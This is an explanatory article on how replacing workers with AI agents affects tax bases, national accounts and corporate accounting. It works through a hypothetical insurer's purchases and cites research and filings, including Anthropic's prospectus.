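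A company can also have a permanent establishment without a fixed place of business if someone in the country regularly concludes contracts on its behalf. A sales representative in Lisbon who signed up insurers for the vendor could create a permanent establishment in Portugal. An AI agent that negotiated and accepted the same contracts would not, because the rule requires a "person", which the model treaty defines as an individual, a company or another body of persons. The commentary excludes websites for the same reason. A vendor can thus end Portugal's right to tax its profit by replacing its Lisbon salesperson with software.

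Adding AI agents to the definition of a person wouldn't be enough to fix the rule. Officials could ask where a salesperson worked and for whom. Those questions are harder to answer for an AI agent, which may run in several countries during one negotiation, using one company's model, a second company's application and a third company's servers.

### How corporate groups divide the profit

A country that has the right to tax a company still has to determine the company's profit. Companies in the same group can set almost any price for what they sell each other, so transfer pricing rules require them to charge roughly what unrelated companies would. Tax officials look at what each company does, what it owns and which risks it bears.

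In a typical corporate group, the company that owns a data center earns little profit, even though its assets are expensive. Plowgian and colleagues explain that its staff do routine maintenance, while people elsewhere decide where to build, how much capacity to buy and which services to sell. The company that employs those people therefore bears the main risks and earns most of the return. Plowgian and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that a large data center creates only a little over 50 permanent jobs.

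Suppose the Icelandic company spends $2 million on hosting the agents and adds an 8 percent markup. It earns $160,000 and, at Iceland's 20 percent rate, pays $32,000 in tax. The US vendor earns the remaining $4.34 million of profit, on which it owes about $911,000 before any credits or export tax breaks. The Icelandic company bears 36 percent of the two companies' costs but earns less than 4 percent of their profit.

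Iceland might reply that its cheap electricity and cold air make the service more profitable. Plowgian and colleagues answer that landowners will take much of this extra profit by charging more, and that any remainder belongs to the company that chose the site and could have gone elsewhere. This is plausible while many countries compete for data centers, but less so where power and building permits are scarce, since the government or the local company may then have more bargaining power.

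AI puts more strain on rules that allocate profit according to where people make decisions. If software plans capacity and sets prices, most of the profit still goes to whichever company employs the few people who supervise it, and those people are easier to move than a data center. Participants in a 2026 KPMG roundtable thought AI would intensify old disputes about where profits belong but not change their nature.

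### Payroll formulas in the US states

States divide a company's total profit by formula rather than pricing each transaction inside the company. The traditional formula gave equal weight to a state's share of the company's property, payroll and sales. Most states with a corporate income tax now use sales alone, partly because a payroll factor raises a company's tax when it hires locally. Florida still generally gives a quarter of the weight to payroll, a quarter to property and half to sales.

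If a claims-processing contractor earns $40 million in profit and has half its property, half its payroll and a fifth of its sales in Florida, the state taxes 35 percent of the profit, or $14 million. Suppose the company then replaces all its Florida staff with an AI subscription. The subscription fee isn't payroll, and it probably isn't rent on property either, because it pays for a service. If profit stays the same, Florida's share falls to 22.5 percent, or $9 million. At a tax rate of 5.5 percent, the state loses $275,000 a year, plus whatever else it loses when the workers' pay stops.

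In a state that apportions income by sales alone, replacing workers with AI does not change the share of a company's income that the state can tax. Most such states also assign the sale of a service to the place where the customer benefits from it, while the federal rule assigns it to the place where the service is performed. An AI vendor with many customers in a state can therefore owe income tax there without having any employees or servers in the state.

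### Sales tax and value-added tax

Sales tax also depends on how a product is classified. US states generally tax sales of goods but only some services, and their rules differ on software that customers use remotely. New York taxes access to ready-made software as if the customer had bought a copy, while California generally doesn't tax it.

Texas taxes data processing but exempts a fifth of the price. If the AI agents' work counts as data processing, a Texas insurer would pay $500,000 on a $10 million subscription at the state rate of 6.25 percent. If it counts as insurance claims processing, which Texas taxes in full when a company buys it from outside, the insurer would pay $625,000. Since wages bear no sales tax, ordinary sales tax can already make AI more expensive relative to staff, without the special levies on tokens that some reformers propose.

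Washington State taxes automated digital services but used to exempt those that consisted mainly of human effort after the customer placed an order. A vendor that replaced its analysts with AI could therefore lose the exemption. Lawmakers repealed the exemption effective October 2025.

Most other rich countries have a value-added tax (VAT). Each business charges VAT on its sales and reclaims the VAT on its purchases, so the tax falls on the final consumer. When a business buys a service, the European Union generally taxes it in the customer's country, regardless of who performs it or where the servers are. If the seller is abroad, the customer calculates and reports the VAT itself. For sales to consumers, the EU distinguishes electronic services, which run essentially automatically, from services that people perform. A consumer in Germany who buys legal advice from an American company's chatbot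 pays 19 percent VAT, which the company has to collect. Advice from a lawyer in New York is generally free of EU VAT, although some EU countries have rules that tax it.

For the Portuguese insurer, VAT is the largest tax on the transaction. The rate in mainland Portugal is 23 percent, or $2.3 million on the subscription. Insurers don't charge VAT on most of their policies, so they generally can't reclaim the VAT they pay on purchases. Wages carry no VAT, but Portuguese employers pay social security contributions of 23.75 percent on them, so the insurer faces almost the same tax rate on AI agents as on claims handlers. A Portuguese retailer can reclaim the VAT, so it would bear neither tax if it replaced its customer service staff with the same subscription.

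## How do national accounts record AI?

Governments use national accounts to forecast how much tax they will collect on wages, profits and spending, though the accounts don't determine what any taxpayer owes. When the insurer replaces its claims handlers with AI, statisticians have to classify its spending on the AI as either investment or a running cost. Their choice changes measured GDP and the labor share, even though the insurer processes the same claims.

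### AI as a kind of software

The 2008 System of National Accounts (SNA), on which most countries still base their statistics, doesn't mention AI. The 2025 edition treats it as software. A draft chapter for that edition, the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, defines AI as the capability of a computer program, or a system it controls, to recognize, reason, communicate and predict in ways that emulate people. The draft includes AI in an asset class called "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems" and encourages countries to report it there as an "of which" item. For example, a country might report $600 billion of software investment, of which $80 billion was AI. The IMF, which helps write these standards, encourages countries to adopt them by 2029 or 2030.

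The definition covers a bank's fraud detector and Netflix's film recommendations as well as an agent that processes claims. A large figure for AI therefore wouldn't show that firms were replacing staff.

A small figure wouldn't show the opposite either, because the line covers only AI that someone owns as an asset. If every US insurer replaced its claims handlers with a pay-per-use AI service, the insurance industry's AI investment could stay at zero. The United Nations' *Outcome of the Global Consultation on the Draft 2025 SNA/BPM7* records that participants asked how an "of which" item would help analyze labor markets, one of its stated purposes. The editors proposed rewording the passage.

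### Why statisticians chose software

The reasoning comes from *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note by the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, which represents the international organizations behind the SNA. The group compared seven official definitions of AI and found that they all describe a system or technology that carries out cognitive tasks with some autonomy, either on its own or inside a device. It decided that AI fits best among intellectual property products, the class of assets that includes software, research and film originals. The 2008 SNA defines these products as the result of research or innovation leading to knowledge that developers can profit from because they can keep others from freely using it.

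The Working Group admitted that AI was an imperfect fit for the category of intellectual property products. People use a blueprint or a formula to do something, but AI seemed to the group to go "beyond the embodiment of knowledge" and to do work that normally takes human intelligence. The group therefore widened the category's definition to include AI systems, but left out the hardware for practical reasons.

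Performing tasks is a weak reason to separate AI from other software, since a payroll program also does what clerks used to do. But the group considered only what kind of asset AI is, not whether it is an asset at all. It did expect AI to automate jobs in customer service, consulting and transport, though it thought this might be "some time off". It responded by asking for more detailed statistics.

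### How statisticians value an AI system

Statisticians value purchased software at the price the firm paid. They value software that a firm develops for itself at an estimated market price or, if they can't estimate one, at the cost of production. Few firms sell the models they train for their own use, so statisticians usually value an in-house model at cost.

The Working Group recommended leaving the cost of training data out of the value of in-house AI. The group thought it logical to include this cost, because a company that sold a model would set a price that recovered it. But the 2025 SNA also makes data a separate asset, so statisticians who included the cost in both places would count it twice. The United Nations draft allows an exception for data that a firm assembles solely to produce one AI program and cannot reuse.

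Suppose the insurer's $10 million for training a model consists of $6 million for engineers, $3 million for rented compute and $1 million for staff who label old claims. Statisticians would normally record $9 million as AI and $1 million as data. If the labeled claims had no other use, statisticians could record all $10 million as AI. The choice changes recorded AI investment but not total investment. Data that an AI system needs while it runs, such as a weather feed, counts as a service that the user consumes.

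When a machine contains AI, statisticians count the whole machine as equipment. In the Working Group's example, they count a farmer's purchase of a self-driving tractor as investment in a tractor. A country's farms and factories could therefore buy many machines with AI without adding much to the AI line in its national accounts.

The rules on how long AI lasts already look doubtful, because newer models quickly make older ones obsolete. The Working Group expected AI to learn from experience and so stay useful for longer than ordinary software. Under the UN draft, a long life is likewise appropriate for many AI programs. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two thirds a year. At that rate, a year after spending $3 million on training compute, the insurer could match the result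 for about $1 million. If it replaced the model after ten months, the model would strictly fail the one-year test for a fixed asset.

### When a subscription becomes an asset

A software license is a fixed asset if the customer expects to use the software in production for more than a year and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership. In its draft chapter on fixed assets, the United Nations gives statisticians some signs to look for:

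- A single payment for several years of use suggests an asset.
- Regular payments under a multiyear contract also buy an asset if the customer is, in economic terms, the owner of the copy.
- Regular payments without a long-term contract buy a service, which for a business is intermediate consumption.
- If a large first payment precedes smaller ones, the first is investment and the rest pay for a service.

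A long-term software license is the customer's asset wherever the software is located, even in a distant data center. A customer can also count as the owner of a cloud company's server if the customer has a long-term contract for dedicated access and bears the operating risk. US tax regulations, by contrast, classify remote access to a server as a service.

The insurer's one-year subscription to AI agents is intermediate consumption, but it could count as investment if it renewed automatically. For practical reasons, the United Nations draft treats a one-year software license that renews automatically like a longer one. If statisticians regarded the renewing subscription as a software license rather than a cloud service, the $10 million would count as investment and GDP would be $10 million higher. Net domestic product, which is GDP minus depreciation, would hardly change, because the insurer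 would use up the license within the year.

### The four purchases in the accounts

A firm's value added is its output minus its intermediate consumption, and GDP is roughly the total value added by all producers in the country. Suppose the insurer produces $30 million of services in a year, buys $5 million of ordinary services from other firms and pays $10 million to staff who don't handle claims. It also makes one of the four purchases, each enough to process the year's claims. The table shows the insurer's own accounts in millions of dollars, before depreciation.

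| Purchase | Category | Investment | Value added | Pay | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers | Compensation of employees | 0 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Servers | Equipment | 10 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Training a model | Software and data | 10 | 32 | 17 | 53% |
| One-year subscription | Intermediate consumption | 0 | 15 | 10 | 67% |

Training a model produces the highest value added because statisticians count the model as a $10 million product that the insurer makes for itself. They add the $10 million to the insurer's output and subtract only the cost of the rented compute. The labor share is higher than with servers because the engineers' and labelers' pay counts as labor income.

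The servers add $10 million to US investment. If they come from abroad, though, statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so the purchase itself doesn't raise GDP. The freely available model that the insurer loads onto them adds nothing, because the insurer doesn't pay for it.

The subscription reduces the insurer's value added by $10 million, but the money becomes the vendor's revenue. If a US vendor pays $1 million in wages and buys nothing from other firms, the two companies together have value added of $25 million, the same as when the insurer employed claims handlers. Together they pay workers $11 million rather than $20 million, so the labor share falls from 80 to 44 percent.

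If the vendor is in Singapore, the subscription is an import. US value added is then only $15 million, and the labor share is 67 percent. Replacing the handlers with foreign AI therefore lowers the labor share less than replacing them with American AI, although the handlers lose the same wages and the United States has less income left to tax. A finance ministry that watched only the labor share would underestimate how much of its tax base it had lost, especially in a country that imports nearly all its AI.

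### Why AI earns no wages

Compensation of employees is what employers pay people, in cash or benefits, for their work. An AI system can't receive compensation because it isn't a member of a household and can't own money. If an insurer owns the system, the system's contribution is counted in the insurer's operating surplus, which is roughly what remains of value added after pay and taxes on production. If the insurer rents the system, the fee goes to the vendor, which divides it among its staff, suppliers and owners.

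AI that replaces staff can thus appear in a firm's accounts either as a lower labor share or as more purchased services. The second is easy to mistake for ordinary outsourcing. If the insurer dismissed its claims handlers and paid $10 million to a contractor that employed 100 people to do the same job, its accounts would look the same as they do with the AI subscription. Statisticians could tell the difference only from the contractor's accounts, so they can't tell from industry figures alone which employers are replacing people with AI.

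### Capital that the customer doesn't own

In *Is Software Eating the World?*, the economists Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) try to correct these industry figures. They regard AI as a combination of software, data and computing power, all of which the national accounts already count as capital. In their view, a firm that pays for cloud AI is in effect renting capital, so statisticians who record the fee as intermediate consumption miss the capital that the firm uses.

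Their correction adds the fee to the customer's capital income and subtracts it from the provider's. The insurer's value added rises from $15 million to $25 million and its labor share falls from 67 to 40 percent, as if it had bought servers. National totals stay about the same because the two changes cancel out, although Bontadini and colleagues warn that total capital income may be overstated if providers earn economic rents.

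The correction is useful for finding where firms use AI, but other rented assets have the same problem. Statisticians also record the rent on an office as intermediate consumption, so an insurer that leases its headquarters seems to use less capital than one that owns it. AI makes the problem worse because so many customers rent it, usually with no long-term contract that would make it their asset.

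Official accounts don't yet separate AI from other software and equipment, so Bontadini and colleagues can't measure its share of income directly. They instead measure the share going to digital capital in US nonfarm business from 1987 to 2024. That share has risen sharply since 2017, but much of the increase is in the industries that produce software. In other industries it has risen only modestly, though adding back cloud fees raises it appreciably. Those fees pay for ordinary storage and computing as well as AI. The results are therefore consistent with AI spreading through the economy, but they don't show how much of the change is due to AI.

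### Separate accounts for AI

A satellite account regroups figures from the national accounts around a topic without changing GDP. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has published one for the digital economy. The bureau has counted software as investment since 1999 and research since 2013, so US investment figures already include a lot of spending on AI but don't list it separately.

*Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an OECD working paper, tries to fill the gap by estimating how much of each published total for European Union countries is AI, using data on patents, university courses and the workforce. Unlike the SNA, it counts skills, including corporate training, as investment, so its estimates aren't directly comparable with an official AI line.

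Korinek and McKelvey go further. They imagine that all US data centers and AI laboratories are on an island that imports electricity and human labor and exports AI services. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports:

| "AI GDP" in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Training and research computing | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labor for AI services | −11.0 |
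| Data center labor | −0.4 |
| **Total** | **250.7** |

The total is rough because Korinek and McKelvey assume that companies divide their computing equally between training models and running them, and that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing. The total is also gross, meaning it does not subtract the wear on chips that may last only a few years, so it would overstate the income left for a government to tax.

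In current dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in 2025. After adjusting for quality, Korinek and McKelvey put the growth at about 2,660 percent, mainly because they estimate that the price of AI work of a given quality falls by 94 percent a year, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. At 2023 prices, AI output in 2025 would be worth $31 trillion, about as much as the US economy produces in a year. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the figure is some indication of technical capacity but very little indication of income.

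The size of the quality adjustment is uncertain. Bontadini and colleagues find that prices fall by 38.5 percent a year after adjusting for capability. At that rate, $100 of AI work would cost $38 two years later, while at Korinek and McKelvey's rate it would cost 36 cents. Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance. Bontadini and colleagues divide the launch price of each of 19 leading models by its score on a capability index. Their method is harder to defend, because the index has no natural zero and a score of 150 doesn't mean 15 percent more capability than a score of 130. But Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that a test score may also overstate how useful the cheapest model is at work.

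Tax forecasters can mostly avoid this dispute over quality adjustment because governments tax dollars, not capability. In the policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) are right that governments can't yet use official statistics to estimate what a tax on AI would raise. They also worry that a finance ministry using conventional data will underestimate the danger to its wage tax base. Spending that more than doubles each year is reason enough to take that worry seriously, whatever the right quality adjustment. They urge statistical agencies to start building satellite accounts for AI now.

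### Is "digital labor" a third factor of production?

The business software company Salesforce markets its AI agents as "digital labor", and in 2016 the consulting firm Accenture proposed treating AI as a new factor of production alongside capital and labor. Accenture's proposal would add a third main type of income to the national accounts, next to compensation of employees and operating surplus. Korinek and McKelvey's island resembles such an account, but they offer it as a supplement to GDP.

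The best argument for a new factor is that AI may replace workers instead of just making them more productive. Korinek and McKelvey note that economists once worried that GDP was missing the gains from the internet, but that later research found the error too small to explain the productivity slowdown. They argue that human time and attention limited those gains, and that AI could remove that limit. Some vendors also charge for AI much as a contractor charges for labor. Salesforce, for instance, has charged a fixed price per conversation its agents complete.

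A machine doesn't become labor by replacing workers. Power looms replaced weavers, but economists still count the looms as capital because people produced and owned them, and their owners could get more of them. All of this is true of an AI agent. A firm can double its number of agents by renting more chips, whereas a country that wants to double its workforce has to wait decades or admit many immigrants.

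A separate type of income would also be hard to measure. The vendor's surplus comes from using chips, software and data together, and the "digital labor" within it has no market price. Statisticians could use the wages the AI replaces instead, but they might then record more income than the vendor receives. If the insurer's subscription fell to $2 million, they would still record the $10 million in replaced wages as income from AI.

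Economists can describe AI's effect on workers without adding a new factor of production. If one AI agent does exactly what one claims handler does, an economist can add 100 agents to 100 handlers when calculating how many claims the insurer can process, and still assign all the agents' income to their owner. The effect on workers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between capital and labor when prices change. Cheaper AI lowers labor's share of costs if the elasticity is above one, but raises it if the elasticity is below one, because firms then don't buy enough additional AI to offset the lower price.

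Bontadini and colleagues estimate elasticities below one for digital capital, using data on nine industries in 12 countries from 1998 to 2019. They estimate that when digital capital becomes 10 percent cheaper, spending on labor rises by about 4 percent relative to spending on digital capital. When they simulate digital prices falling by 10 percent every year, the labor share rises, which is consistent with capital that still needs people to work with it. But they warn that AI could push the elasticities above one, and their data exclude the software industry and end before today's AI agents existed.

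If that happened, AI would be a new kind of capital that could replace people in a much wider range of work than looms or computers could. Its owners would still receive the income. Supporters of a "digital labor" factor could reasonably ask for better information about where AI replaces people. A satellite account could provide this by listing each industry's purchases of AI, including subscriptions, next to its employment and pay.

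## How do company accounts record AI?

When the insurer pays for an AI system, its accountants have to decide whether the cost is an expense or an asset. An expense reduces that year's profit by the full amount. If they capitalize the cost, they record an asset and write it off over the years the insurer expects to use it. The choice rarely changes the insurer's federal income tax, but it affects how investors, and managers whose bonuses depend on reported profit, compare AI with staff.

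Listed companies in most countries follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). American companies follow those of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB).

### Why a model can be an asset and a workforce can't

The international standard for software, patents and similar items is IAS 38. It defines an intangible asset as an identifiable asset, other than money, that has no physical form. IAS Plus' *IAS 38 — Intangible Assets*, a summary by the accounting firm Deloitte, breaks this down into three tests:

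- **Identifiability:** the company could sell or license the item separately, or holds it through a contract or other legal right.
- **Control:** the company can get the benefits of the item and keep others from getting them.
- **Future economic benefits:** the item should bring in revenue or cut costs.

The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets* also requires a company that passes these tests to show that the benefits are probable and that it can measure the cost reliably. Otherwise, the company records the cost as an expense.

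The weights of a model that the insurer trained for itself can pass all three tests. The insurer could sell the file, and it can keep competitors from using it through passwords and confidentiality agreements. Even if copyright doesn't protect the weights, trade secrecy can give a company control. The freely available model on the insurer's servers fails the control test, since anyone can download it.

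A trained workforce also fails the control test. IFRS Community's *Recognition and Cost of Intangible Assets (IAS 38)* gives employees' expertise and spending on their training as the most common examples of benefits that a company doesn't sufficiently control. A claims handler can leave for a competitor days after finishing a $20,000 course. National accountants don't count her skill as an asset either, but because nobody else can do her learning for her.

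European football clubs illustrate the control test. If a club pays another club €50 million for a player on a five-year contract, it records an asset and writes off €10 million a year. The asset is the right to register the player, which the club controls and can sell, not the player's talent. An equally talented player from the club's own youth team adds almost nothing to its recorded assets.

The owner of an AI model's file controls the model's skill, so an insurer that spends $1 million developing a model might record an asset. It could never do so for $1 million spent on training its staff. Investment in people therefore looks like a cost even if it brings the same benefits. The difference is partly justified, because a lender could seize and sell the model if the insurer went bankrupt.

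### When does research become an asset?

Something a company makes itself must do more than pass the three tests. IAS 38 divides such projects into a research phase, when the company records all its spending as an expense, and a development phase, when it can capitalize the cost. Moore Global's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets* lists six things a company must show to reach the second phase. It must be technically able to finish the asset, intend to finish it, be able to use or sell it, and have the resources to do so. It must also show that the asset will probably bring benefits and be able to measure its spending.

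These conditions leave a lot to judgment. European carmakers capitalize much of the cost of developing new cars, while drug companies usually treat development costs as expenses until regulators approve the drug. A new AI model is more like a new drug, because its developer doesn't know how useful it will be until late in the project. But developers can predict some measures of a model's performance from smaller training runs, so the comparison isn't exact.

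US rules treat research and development costs as expenses by default. The main exception is software, including "internal-use" software that a company runs for itself or that its customers reach only through the internet. According to Deloitte, the older version of this exception requires a company to start capitalizing costs once the preliminary stage of a project is over. That worked for projects that moved from planning to coding in sequence, but programmers now often plan, build and test in repeated short rounds.

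In September 2025, the FASB issued ASU 2025-06, an update that removes the stages. According to RSM's *Accounting for software costs* (2025), the update requires a company to start capitalizing costs once managers have committed the money and will probably complete the project and use the software as intended. The company can't capitalize costs while there is significant uncertainty about development. Crowe's *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance* explains that novel or unproven features can create such uncertainty, which the company may be able to resolve only by coding and testing. Companies must apply the update to financial years that begin after December 15, 2027, but can adopt it earlier.

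The FASB expects little change for most software, but it expects companies to capitalize less of the cost of software they sell through the cloud, which is how most AI developers sell their models. Developers spend most of the money for a frontier model before they finish testing it. A company that adapts a proven model to a routine task faces less uncertainty and can capitalize more of the cost. US accounts may therefore show a modest customer service model as a larger asset than a far more capable frontier model.

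### Why a subscription is usually an expense

The IFRS Interpretations Committee, which advises companies on applying the international standards, concluded in 2019 that a cloud software customer with only a right to future access doesn't control the software, because the supplier still runs it and can let others use it. The customer has bought a service and records the cost as it receives the service. If the insurer pays $10 million on July 1 for a year of AI agents, it has a $5 million asset on December 31, which is a prepayment rather than an AI system.

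In 2021 the committee extended this reasoning to the cost of configuring or customizing cloud software. Suppose the insurer spends another $1 million on programmers who adapt the vendor's agents to its claims. It usually has to record the money as an expense, since it doesn't control the software they are adapting. It may be able to record an asset if the programmers write separate code that the insurer controls.

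US rules lead to the same result for the subscription. A customer has a software license only if it can take the software away without a significant penalty and run it elsewhere. But the FASB lets customers capitalize many of the costs of setting up a cloud service, so an American insurer could probably spread much of the $1 million over the life of the contract.

### The insurer's four purchases

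The insurer makes each purchase at the start of the year, and special rules for insurance contracts don't apply. The $10 million of servers counts as equipment under both sets of standards. With a five-year life, the servers reduce the first year's profit by $2 million and leave an $8 million asset. The subscription and the claims handlers' wages each reduce profit by the full $10 million.

Suppose the insurer spends $4 million finding out whether the idea for the model works and $6 million training and testing the chosen design. Under international standards, the $4 million is an expense and the $6 million can become an asset. Under the new US rule, the whole $10 million could be an expense if the design is novel enough.

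The insurer's first-year reported profit is thus $8 million higher if it buys servers than if it pays claims handlers, although it spends the same cash and gets the same federal tax deduction. Deducting the servers' full cost immediately saves $2.1 million of tax, but only $420,000 of that relates to the first year's depreciation. Accountants record the other $1.68 million as a deferred tax liability, an estimate of the extra tax the insurer will owe later. A company that keeps buying servers can therefore report a fairly normal tax expense while paying very little tax.

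### What Anthropic's prospectus shows about training costs

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, the company had $16.286 billion of revenue and recorded $8.945 billion of "compute and infrastructure" expense, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that until recently Anthropic mainly bought computing as a service from cloud companies and recorded the expense as the capacity became available.

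Under that method, the cost of training on rented computers reduces profit before the finished model earns anything. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, but 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Answering customers' requests probably didn't cost two and a half times what they paid, so the earlier figure presumably includes a lot of training.

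International standards don't seem to produce a very different result in practice. Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese developers that report under these standards and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, also include the cost of renting computing power to train models in their research expenses.

Whether a developer expenses or capitalizes training greatly affects its reported profit when each model costs more than the last. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model in year one. In year two, the model earns $2 billion after running costs, and the developer spends $3 billion training a successor. If it records training as an expense, it loses $1 billion each year. If it capitalizes training and writes off each model in the year it sells it, it breaks even in year one and makes $1 billion in year two. Investors can reasonably prefer either method, since the figures under capitalization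 depend on the successor selling well.

Accountants also treat a model that a company buys differently from one it builds. If a larger company took over this developer, it would have to estimate the value of the model's weights and record them as an asset, even though the weights had not changed.

Anthropic has started to lease computing equipment directly. Strauss and O'Reilly report $161 billion in five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accountants treat these leases more like investments in equipment, which can improve operating profit without saving any money. Suppose a company pays $10 million at the end of each year for five years. Under a service contract, its operating expenses are $10 million a year. Under a lease treated like a purchase, with an interest rate of 8 percent, it records an asset and a debt of about $39.9 million, and its operating expenses are about $8 million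 a year in depreciation. Interest, about $3.2 million in the first year, is deducted after operating profit, so total profit is at first lower than under the service contract.

Most of what Anthropic has promised to spend is not yet an expense or a debt in its accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Companies generally disclose such commitments but don't record them as liabilities until the supplier delivers, much as they don't record future wages until employees do the work.

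### How long does an AI chip last?

Once a company owns its chips, its profit depends partly on how long it expects to use them. If the insurer assumes a life of four years rather than five, annual depreciation on its servers rises from $2 million to $2.5 million. If it assumes six years, depreciation falls to about $1.67 million. The largest technology companies have published these lives for their servers, along with the expected effect of changing them:

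| Company | Server life | Change | Effect in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 4 in 2023 | $3 billion more net profit |
| Microsoft | Up to 6 years | Up from 4 in fiscal 2023 | $3.7 billion more operating profit |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Up from 5 in 2025 | $2.9 billion less depreciation |
| Amazon | 5 years for some servers | Down from 6 in 2025 | $0.7 billion less operating profit |

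Amazon said it shortened the assumed life of some equipment because AI was developing faster. The other big cloud companies have only lengthened their assumed lives since 2020, according to Elder (2026) in *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*, a Financial Times column. He contrasts Alphabet's assumed life of six years with Nvidia's release of a new chip architecture about every three years.

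The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software can keep hardware productive for longer. Companies can also move older chips from training to less demanding work.

Rajgopal argues that the fact that a chip still runs doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment was worthwhile. A chip may work perfectly after six years but earn so little in its later years that most of its cost should have been charged in the first three. The usual method of charging an equal amount each year would then overstate early profits, even though six years was the correct useful life.

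Chip rental prices are better evidence than whether the chips still run, but they depend on how scarce computing is. Rijo reports that Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. A shortage like that makes old chips valuable, but it is risky to assume that it will last as long as the chips.

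If the assumed life is too long, the company will eventually have to write off the remaining value. US rules can delay this. Rajgopal explains that an American company compares its equipment's recorded value with the undiscounted cash it expects from using and selling the equipment, while international rules use discounted cash. Suppose a group of servers has a recorded value of $6 million and will earn $2.1 million at the end of each of the next three years. An American company records no loss because the total is $6.3 million. Discounted at 8 percent, the cash is worth about $5.4 million, so a company using international standards would write off about $590,000, unless it could sell the servers for more than $5.4 million.

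Assuming a longer useful life for chips doesn't reduce the total cost that a company eventually records, or change its federal tax deduction for them. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether investors are overpaying for shares. It affects public revenue indirectly, because overestimated profits could encourage companies to build too much and then deduct the losses.

### Separating pay from machines

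Investors often can't tell from an income statement how much a company spends on people. A line such as "cost of revenue" can combine wages, depreciation and cloud fees. ASU 2024-03, which the FASB issued in November 2024, requires public companies to break down such lines in a note, separately listing employee compensation, depreciation, amortization of intangible assets and purchases of inventory, where each applies. It applies to annual reports for financial years beginning after December 15, 2026. A new international standard, IFRS 18, requires a similar breakdown from 2027.

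If the insurer replaced its claims handlers with its own servers, the note would show $10 million less in pay and $2 million more in depreciation. If it bought the subscription instead, pay would fall by the same amount, but the $10 million fee would go into the remainder, which companies only have to describe in words. AI would then be hard to tell apart from ordinary outsourcing, as it is in the national accounts. The FASB could fix much of this by requiring a separate figure for cloud and AI services, though companies would first need a common definition.

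The IASB began a comprehensive review of IAS 38 in 2024 but has not yet changed the tests. Cloud computing was among the first difficult cases it considered. Many investors would like balance sheets to show more of the value of software and data that companies produce themselves, but those figures would depend heavily on managers' forecasts.

The table compares how the insurer's $10 million purchases are classified under the three bodies of rules. The classifications depend mainly on what the insurer controls and for how long, and none of them changes if the AI replaces a worker.

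| Purchase | Federal income tax | National accounts | Company accounts, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Deduct $10 million at once | Investment in equipment | $2 million expense, $8 million asset |
| Training a model in the US | Deduct $10 million at once | Investment in software and data | International: $4 million expense, $6 million asset. US: up to $10 million expense |
| One-year subscription | Deduct $10 million as a business expense | Intermediate consumption | $10 million expense |
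| Claims handlers | Deduct $10 million as wages | Compensation of employees | $10 million expense |

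## How much revenue is lost when AI replaces a worker?

The loss depends on who gets the money the employer saves and whether the worker finds another job. Suppose the insurer replaces a claims handler who earns $100,000 a year with an AI service that costs $30,000. The federal government loses the tax on her pay but collects more from companies and their shareholders.

### One replacement in dollars

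Payroll tax on the claims handler's $100,000 salary is 15.3 percent, or $15,300, split equally between her and the insurer. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo 2020) uses an average income tax rate of about 10 percent for people outside the top 5 percent of earners. At that rate she owes $10,000 in income tax, though a single person without children would owe closer to $13,000. Excluding benefits such as health insurance, she costs the insurer $107,650, of which the government gets $25,300.

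The AI service saves the insurer $77,650. If the insurer keeps its prices the same, its taxable profit rises by that amount and it owes another $16,300 in corporate tax. Suppose the AI seller is also American, and its $30,000 fee is split into $10,000 of profit, $5,000 for US staff and $15,000 for chips, electricity and other supplies. The seller owes $2,100 on its profit, and the tax on its staff's pay is about $1,200. For simplicity, assume the government collects nothing from the spending on supplies.

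Shareholders also owe tax when they receive dividends or sell shares. The top rate is 23.8 percent, but *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes that well-off owners effectively pay only 9 percent on their gains. The effective rate is lower because owners can put off selling, and their heirs never owe tax on gains made before they inherited.

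| Federal tax | With the claims handler | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax on her salary | $15,300 | 0 |
| Her income tax | $10,000 | 0 |
| Corporate tax on the insurer's added profit | 0 | $16,300 |
| Corporate tax on the seller's profit | 0 | $2,100 |
| Taxes on the seller's staff | 0 | $1,200 |
| Tax on shareholders of both companies | 0 | $6,200 |
| **Total** | **$25,300** | **$25,800** |

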